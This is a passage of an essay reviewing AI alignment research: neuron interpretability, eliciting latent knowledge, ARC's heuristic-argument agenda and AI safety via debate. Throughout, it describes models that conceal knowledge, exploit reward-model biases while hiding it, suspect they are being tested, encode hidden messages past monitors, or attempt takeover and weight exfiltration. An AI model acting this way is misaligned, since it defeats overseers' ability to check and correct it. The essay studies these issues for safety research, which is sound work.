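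Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire have begun to test this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations, which cause much of the argument over what counts as one job, therefore seem to matter little to the model's overall performance.

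They then had AI agents describe each neuron they studied, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 100 and the predictions are 95% accurate whether it fires or not. Out of 10,000 passages, the second model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of its flags would be false.

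They also ran harder tests. When they removed a neuron and put back activations guessed from its description, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second model also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have unrelated functions.

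Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judged neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is the same even though the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on such examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, the kind of exploratory work that remained the best argument for SAEs.

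In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) points out that all such results depend on the texts researchers choose. The user asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and for predictions more informative than reading the prompt.

A decisive test would combine these demands. One team would write descriptions of neurons and commit to them before testing. A second team, preferably of sceptics, would choose new inputs on which rival descriptions disagree. For neuron 4e:55, these might include a slice of pizza, which has a V shape but no cat or car, and a cat photographed so that its face looks round. The first team would then predict how strongly each neuron fires and how removing it changes the network's output. The same procedure should do much worse on random directions, which Tigges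 and colleagues used as a baseline in their study of neurons' roles. It should also do much worse on untrained networks, whose SAE features received interpretability ratings about as good as those from trained ones. If descriptions of real neurons clearly beat these baselines on the second team's inputs, an observer's ingenuity could no longer explain the labels. Nanda's complaint about loose definitions would be right if the descriptions worked only on inputs like the ones that had suggested them.

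## Is eliciting latent knowledge still a live problem after its first solutions failed?

In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), researchers train a reporter to say what a network knows, even where no person could check the answer. Researchers who label neurons instead hope to find out what a network knows by examining its parts.

### The vault

Christiano and colleagues explained the problem in 2021 with an AI that operates the machinery of a building designed to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes a camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If a plan lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and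 leave with the real one, the video still looks perfect.

The predictor can predict that video correctly only if its calculations account for the thief's picture somewhere, so a reporter could read that information. People cannot correctly label scenes that fool them, but they can train the reporter on easy scenes, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. They would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

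| Scene | Translator | Simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

Training corrects a reporter only when its answer differs from the label. In the first two scenes both reporters match the label, and the third scene is not in the training data, so they get the same score. More labelled scenes of this kind would not help, because people could judge those too. If a fake picture got into the data with the label "yes", the simulator would score higher than the translator.

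An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem. If 20 of 1,000 test scenes contain a theft that nobody can see, the simulator misses all 20 thefts but is still right 98% of the time.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC worked on this as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a plausible situation where that method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to defeat a proposal, because ARC wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

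The builder first tried to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then label the scenes truthfully. Those labels would rule out a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the predictor might still learn things that people could not discover with a similar amount of computing. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so they could not use it to answer the question.

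Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to penalties on how the reporter works inside. ARC also ran a public contest in early 2022, which produced more ideas of this sort. The main families, with the counterexample that broke each, were these:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simple reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
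| Prefer fast reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating people may be easy on the training scenes |
| Penalise reading the end of the predictor's calculation | A simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft happens |
| Check answers across similar scenes | A simulator treats each scene separately | A reporter can learn to look consistent |
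| Demand similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | A simulator's answer flips as soon as tampering becomes invisible | A tiny internal change, like adding the word "not", can mean a big change in the world |
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activity | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can hide a code in its wording or in details nobody can check |
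| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Small updates may preserve honesty | A predictor can start using a completely new way of predicting |

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve ELK. ARC then described new counterexamples that broke the prize-winning proposals. ARC found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

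These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem. Most assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. That could be true of some future network, but nobody has measured it in a real one. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The 2021 report said it was no longer clear that the problem had any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to many technical ones.

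### A proof, and a test of one proposal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. According to the theorem, feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rain but have no record of sunshine. Their feedback can depend only on what they observe, so an agent that predicts how they will judge an answer scores as well as an honest one. Varying the training conditions doesn't help, because such an agent can adapt to the new conditions.

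The theorem rules out a guarantee, but an honest agent could still be the more likely result if networks happen to learn translation more easily. It also doesn't rule out training that depends on a reporter's internal workings as well as its answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this seemed necessary.

Some contestants suggested training a model on the judgements of better and better evaluators, labelled by quality, and then asking it to answer for an ideal one. ARC objected that the model would learn how real evaluators behave and might do anything when given a label that no real evaluator could earn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this proposal with one-digit sums. The model had to judge whether a user's answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for approving it, with s ranging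 from 0.5 to 1.5. A label described how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the label described an evaluator stricter than any in training.

The model then approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to follow the label in only six of them. The task was also much easier than ELK. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than approving it, so the model had practised with evaluators who rewarded honesty. In the vault, even the best available evaluator rewards the wrong answer when the fake picture is good enough.

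### Searching for truth without labels

If labels are the problem, a reporter might do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity for both versions. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

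L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the same formula. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0 to the "No" version if the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be exactly zero, although its outputs don't depend on whether either version is true.

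Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the text, the method tended to find the direction that separated the two words. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could pick up her opinion instead of the right answer. This second result is close to the human simulator, since a language model has to represent what many people believe to predict what they will write.

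*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix that groups similar patterns of the model's internal activity and subtracts each group's average, so that a distraction like the added word stands out less. It does not settle how to tell the model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. People must also prepare suitable questions for the method, because the data must contain clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

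Probes trained with labels did better in a test that Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. They then trained probes on the correct answers to Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that only detected the answer the model was about to give would have done well in training and failed the test. On a scale where 0% matches the model's false answers and 100% matches its true ones, the best probe reached 89%, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. The labels were consistent with either kind of probe, but training mostly produced probes that tracked the correct answer. The best probe also used contrast pairs, so this part of Burns's method remained useful after researchers had lost confidence in its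 unsupervised formula.

### Reading activity out as text

A linear probe answers only one question, but Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer any question about another model's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with more varied training. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that has been trained further. Researchers insert the original model's activity into the oracle's prompt, where words would normally go, and add a question in plain English. The oracle is trained on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the recorded activity.

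Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with planted secrets. One set of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a test with hidden coded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Starting a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish it also works quite well, and needs no access to the model's internals. The oracle equalled or beat methods of this kind on two of three tests.

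It did worse on facts about 100 invented people that other models had learned in training. Given only the activity for a person's name, oracles for the open models identified a fact such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when researchers asked them directly. When the oracles have little information, they guess without expressing any doubt.

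*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty called text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the text that the original model was reading and answer from that text alone. This is another form of the human simulator. An earlier forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, warned that if a reporter does its own reasoning instead of looking at the predictor's, its answers will be no better than its own abilities. More training can also make an oracle worse at reading activations, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

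The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic are trained without questions and known answers. One language model describes a piece of internal activity in a few short paragraphs, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both models for a close match. On a scale where 0 is always guessing the average activity and 1 is a perfect match, the trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

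This escapes the original objection in one respect, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people find the text convincing, but it doesn't depend on whether the text is true either. The design closely resembles a family of proposals from ARC's contest, in which a reporter is rewarded for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activity. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could use a hidden code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the match only slightly worse, which suggests that ordinary meaning carries most of the information. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

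ARC had also described a subtler version, in which the reporter conveys information through its choice of details that nobody can check. Rewording the text would not expose this, because the information lies in what the false details mean. The autoencoders do make many false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source the passage never mentioned. Deleting false claims related to the passage worsened the match more than deleting unrelated ones, although the effect was noisy. Some false statements therefore seem to earn reward, as one would expect from ARC's counterexample, though nothing suggests a deliberate code.

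The best result for these tools comes from an audit of a model with a planted motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. The model learned to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors with an autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any of the training data, which auditors had not reliably done with earlier tools. However, an autoencoder that read a later layer never mentioned the scoring systems. The part of the autoencoder that writes the text also began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained information about the invented study, and its text may have reflected that as well as the activity it was reading.

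Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a suspicion that nobody had planted, by checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The autoencoder's text mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The text also mentioned a test in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate on evaluations fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as it should if the text reflects what the model suspects. But nobody knows what the model suspected in any particular case, so nobody can measure the tool's accuracy.

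### Tycho's stars and the human simulator

ELK's hard core consists of two claims: that a model can hold information it doesn't report, and that some affordable kind of training can make a reporter state that information honestly even where people cannot check it. Models deliberately trained to keep secrets or give false answers provide good evidence for the first claim, but nobody has demonstrated the second.

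The theorem shows that correct feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty, as had been hoped. Contrast-consistent search is best described as absorbed into later probes, which use its contrast pairs but not its formula. Activation oracles and autoencoders are useful for suggesting what to investigate, but they make too many mistakes for anyone to trust a single answer.

The problem has held up better than any of the solutions. Its obstacle is unusually well defined, since people can't provide labels in exactly the cases where they need them. Its counterexamples were also good predictions, as text inversion and useful false details both appeared in tools built years later. Simpler methods, such as asking the model directly or starting its sentence for it, can replace a reporter when a model conceals things badly, but they don't solve the vault problem. Recent work has revived the problem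 and its name, but not the demand for a method that works in the worst case. ARC kept that demand and pursued it through mathematics, beginning with an attempt to detect when a prediction arises for an unusual reason.

The closest historical parallel is Tycho Brahe's objection to Copernicus, which was well reasoned but had one false assumption, that the stars' visible discs were real. ARC's counterexamples are also well reasoned, and most assume that simulation is easier to learn than translation. Mallen's probes are a small piece of evidence against that assumption, as Horrocks's observation was against Tycho's. Canavan and colleagues got poor results with practical methods, which is a reason for caution. An important difference is that translation may become harder with every stronger predictor, whereas stars did not get bigger as telescopes improved, so a good result on today's models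 might not last.

The deciding experiment needs cases where the experimenters know the truth but people could not label it. One team could train a predictor in a simulated world, where the team knows every fact, and include thefts that a person could not detect from the video. A second team would build a reporter using only labels that people could give from watching. To catch reporters that simulate human answers, the first team would also train a reporter that is given the video and the plan but none of the predictor's internal activity, and would count only the scenes where that reporter is wrong. If the second team's reporter kept giving true answers on those scenes as the predictor grew stronger, ELK would look solvable in practice, even without a guarantee. If its answers drifted towards the simulator's, ARC's pessimistic assumption would be right about real networks, and better labels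 would not fix the approach.

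## Can ARC's heuristic arguments supply the missing method?

A reporter that imitates people scores as well as an honest one wherever people can check the answers. ARC therefore looked for a test that does not depend on answers, and began asking why the predictor predicts that the camera will show the diamond. Usually, this is because the diamond is in the room. When a thief puts a picture in front of the lens, the predicted video looks the same for a different reason. A program that had an explanation of the usual case, and could check whether it still applied, could flag the fake picture even if nobody had ever labelled one. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

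For this to work, "reason" needs a definition that a program can use. People do not have to understand the reasons. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate what the network will do.

### Estimating without proof

A heuristic argument is reasoning that leads to an estimate without proving it. Its basic step is the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

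Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a number being prime didn't affect the chance that the number two above it is prime, about one number in (ln N)² would begin a pair. That predicts about 6,250 pairs up to a million. But the number two above an odd number is also odd, and similar patterns hold for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on. Allowing for these patterns raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

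Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, uses another example to contrast this kind of reasoning with sampling. The task is to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. An average score of 0 would mean that exactly half the numbers have an even count.

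Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers, and 520 of them score +1 and 480 score −1. Their scores add up to 40.

- Sampling divides by the 1,000 numbers checked. The average is 40 / 1,000 = 0.04, so 52% of all the numbers would be even.
- A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The numbers we have checked then tell us nothing about the others, whose expected total stays at zero. The average is 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, so 50.000002% would be even.

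The estimates differ by a factor of about a million, which is 2³⁰ divided by 1,000. Sampling assumes the billion unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, while the mechanistic estimate counts only what the checked numbers contribute.

The mechanistic estimate is much better in this case. Among the first billion numbers, odd scores outnumber even ones by 25,216, so the average is about −0.000025. An estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. Winer notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the scores add up to little more than the same number of coin tosses would.

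The same rule can look perverse. Suppose an estimator's argument so far predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs the estimator tries. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the rule requires an estimate of 100 / 2ⁿ, which is almost zero, even though most people would guess that the network always outputs 1. ARC accepts this because it expects there to be a short explanation if the network does always output 1, and the estimator may use that explanation once it has it.

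ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule for the term is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or in any part of it. The rule is strict because a deceptive model might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

### The matching sampling principle

The agenda depends on two conjectures. One is the no-coincidence principle, which is that if a calculation behaves in a way that is wildly improbable according to a simple heuristic argument, some structure explains why. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who, according to ARC, asked why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements.

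The matching sampling principle is easier to test. It holds that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, as long as it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice may be about as long as the list of the network's weights. If there is enough time for 1/ε² random runs, the estimator's error must satisfy

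E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

Here M is the network, θ its weights, x a random input, c a randomly chosen question about the network, π the advice and G the estimator. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling. ARC added c because in the first version the advice could simply state the answer.

Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and a naive argument gives an estimate that it outputs 1 half the time, when the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the advice contains a list of the only ten inputs that matter, 1,024 runs give the exact answer.

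A method that uses a system's structure can sometimes far outperform sampling the whole system. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each failure separately and multiplying the results would take about three million in total.

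The principle also gave ARC a way to measure progress. A visitor had found it hard to turn the latent-knowledge problem into experiments on current models (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025). ARC can now compare any proposed estimator with sampling.

### A small network by hand

ARC's best estimator for random networks uses cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

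Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂). The second computes max(0, h₁ − h₂), and we want the average of this output.

1. Replacing negative values with zero gives h₁ and h₂ a mean of 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341.
2. Their difference therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
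3. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be √0.682 / √(2π) = 0.329.

The true average is 1/(2√π) = 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The difference does not follow a bell curve, because it is zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. Averaging about 120 random runs would typically be as accurate as the first estimate, so the method has little advantage here.

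It does much better on wide networks. Suppose the second layer adds 100 such differences, scaled so that the variance stays at 0.682. A sum of many small independent terms is close to a bell curve, so the error falls from 0.047 to about 0.0002. Sampling would need more than 8 million runs to match that.

### Comparisons with sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested cumulant propagation on plain networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. They found the true averages by brute force, with about 17 billion runs. Their best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order began to do worse than sampling.

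Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a certain class of networks, the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. However, its errors, unlike those of sampling, grow with depth.

The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's value would exceed 3, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. The typical error stayed below 30% even for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. That many random runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one event that rare.

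Earlier experiments on trained networks were less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on small language models with one to four layers. Hilton's team picked a word such as "tree" and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next word. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use as much computation as about 100,000 runs of the model.

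The best method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the word more likely and then corrects for having done so. ARC's own method split the model's final activity into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. Hilton acknowledged that it used only the last layer, so this was a weak test of what a full explanation could do. Still, the loss is a reason not to judge ARC's later results only against plain sampling.

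### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In September he also joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano presents ARC's work as a backup plan. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

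His first bet, which he thinks is very likely right, is that everything computers do has a good explanation. His second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. If so, developers could train an explanation alongside a network using a comparable amount of compute.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, even models trained on real-world data. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks a few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the agenda is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, which would be some time in 2027.

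### From random to trained networks

The second bet is about trained networks, where ARC has made little progress. Cumulant propagation works on random weights because the errors from ignoring higher-order cumulants stay small. Training selects weights that work together, so the cumulants the method ignores may be important in trained networks.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks that show how hard this is. The networks in one family read a list of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers. Researchers deduced from its weights alone that it errs about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 weights. The next one they studied has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons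 compute, such as the largest number so far, and built a better network by hand using the same idea. But they couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

ARC lacks a general way to describe the structure that training adds. Winer suggests describing a network through programs that could have produced it. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm would specify AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. That program would take a very long time to run, but longer programs that run faster might supply the rest of the advice. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

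A finished network's structure might also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no analysis of the weights could recover the explanation. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. If Winer is right that this is necessary, ARC's method could not give a strong guarantee about a model whose training nobody monitored.

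### Facts about the world

Real data creates a different difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. Winer proposes using samples to learn about the world but not about the model. Training has shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to graders and perhaps to fool them.

The hard question is which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the texts it learned from do, and the network contains no deeper reason. An explanation has to accept some facts like this as given. But if it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked", it would be useless for finding deception. ARC has drawn attention to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the obstacles to its agenda. Winer replies that ARC developed much of its current agenda after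 those posts came out.

Christiano's answer is to have one part of the system learn facts about the data and another deduce the model's behaviour from them. This division is clear in chess, where the rules are known and an explanation should be a more efficient way to predict the winner than playing many games. It is much less clear for a model trained on human writing, which has learned a huge number of facts about people. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

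Mechanistic anomaly detection, which was meant to connect heuristic arguments to latent knowledge, is even less developed. Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside. As a partial substitute, Christiano suggests using an estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something terribly wrong. This probability should jump if the model begins a takeover attempt. He concedes that it might not jump if the takeover would also fool the investigators, which is the same problem as the thief's picture.

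### Critics and replies

One commenter under Christiano's announcement objected that alignment is not a property of a network's computation. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what that person wanted, what they knew and who else is affected, and a complete explanation of the weights would not settle these questions. The objection is sound, and Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. But an estimator could still be valuable for events that are easier to define, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

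Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game its explanations too. Christiano replied that behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. A mechanistic estimate could penalise the second model for what it would do elsewhere. This is an advantage in principle, but it requires a complete explanation, and ARC has not achieved one for a network with only 432 weights.

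A third compared the agenda to a bet that P equals NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Christiano answered that the agenda might well fail, but that this had little to do with P and NP. ARC needs to explain only behaviour that training has already found, with the whole training run as a guide, rather than explain arbitrary computations quickly.

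### What regularity would ARC be explaining?

Prout's supporters pointed to atomic weights that clustered near whole numbers, and Strutt calculated the odds against coincidence. ARC's closest equivalent is the record of mathematics and physics. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. But nobody has counted the cases, and people may forget the puzzles they never solved. The record also consists mostly of patterns that people found by hand, so it supports the first bet better than the second, which concerns far more complex patterns found by training.

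ARC clearly names its main obstacle, which is that it can't find the structure in trained networks with a reasonable amount of compute. Its second bet, part of the hard core, is that this can be done, so each year without success is evidence against the hard core itself. By contrast, the chemists' failure to separate isotopes did not count against Prout's idea of a common building material.

The agenda has a better record on predictions. Wu and colleagues' theory implied that the error would shrink at a particular rate as networks became wider, and that it would stop shrinking without two refinements to the algorithm. Experiments confirmed both predictions. By Lakatos's standard this is progressive, although the experiments used random networks, which have learned nothing that needs explaining. No rival has taken over the agenda's central aim. Importance sampling handles some rare events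 well, but it still has to find inputs that trigger them, and a deceptive model might make those inputs very hard to find.

ARC's position most resembles Prout's in 1816, when he had a single excellent calculation, hydrogen's density, and much weaker evidence for the rest of his claim. Prout's supporters never said what would make them give up, whereas Christiano says ARC will abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does, and Winer says continued failure on simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag".

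The 432-weight network would make a good first test. ARC would need a method that matches sampling on this network and on others trained for different tasks, without researchers analysing each one by hand. It would then need to show that, as networks get larger, the compute needed to find explanations grows no faster than the compute needed for training. If it grew much faster, the second bet would fail even if every network had an explanation. A method that worked only on random networks would still be useful to people who study them, and the agenda would then be absorbed, much as Carnot's theorem remained in use after caloric theory was abandoned.

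## Is debate waiting for better judges and protocols, or does it fail on its own terms?

ARC hopes to predict what a network will do without relying on anyone's judgement of its answers. Debate still relies on a human judge, but is meant to make judging easier by training a second AI system to find fault with the first one's answer.

### The game and its theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system for winning, and only one can win. After training, users can take the answer without holding a debate.

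Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The right answer is 6, but one system, Alice, says 7. The rules require her to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 7, so at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false one, and she has to split that range in turn. The debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
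|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's figures for all the other ranges can be true. In the end the judge only has to test whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because it is 3 × 5. The whole argument is a tree with 16 numbers at its tips, but the judge follows only one branch, checking four sums and one number. For the numbers up to about a billion, the judge would only need to check 30 sums and one number. If all of Alice's figures had been true, Bob would have had no false one to point to.

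Irving and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, with a fast computer program in place of the human judge. "Fast" means that the program runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system may offer it a proof to check, it can decide those in a larger class, NP. If two systems argue for a polynomial number of turns and both play perfectly, it can decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Any of them can take the form

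∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, H is the judge and the x's are statements. The line means that Alice can choose an opening statement x₀, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up ruling for her. This is the definition of a winning strategy, so Alice has one exactly when the answer is yes.

Perfect play may take unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented the theorem only as an analogy. For real debaters they relied on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which experiments have to test in each setting. If it is true, both debaters should do best by telling the truth at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This claim is the agenda's hard core, while the rules of the game, the choice of judge and the training method belong to the protective belt.

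"AI safety via debate" reported a small first test. A program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal.

### A flaw that nobody can find

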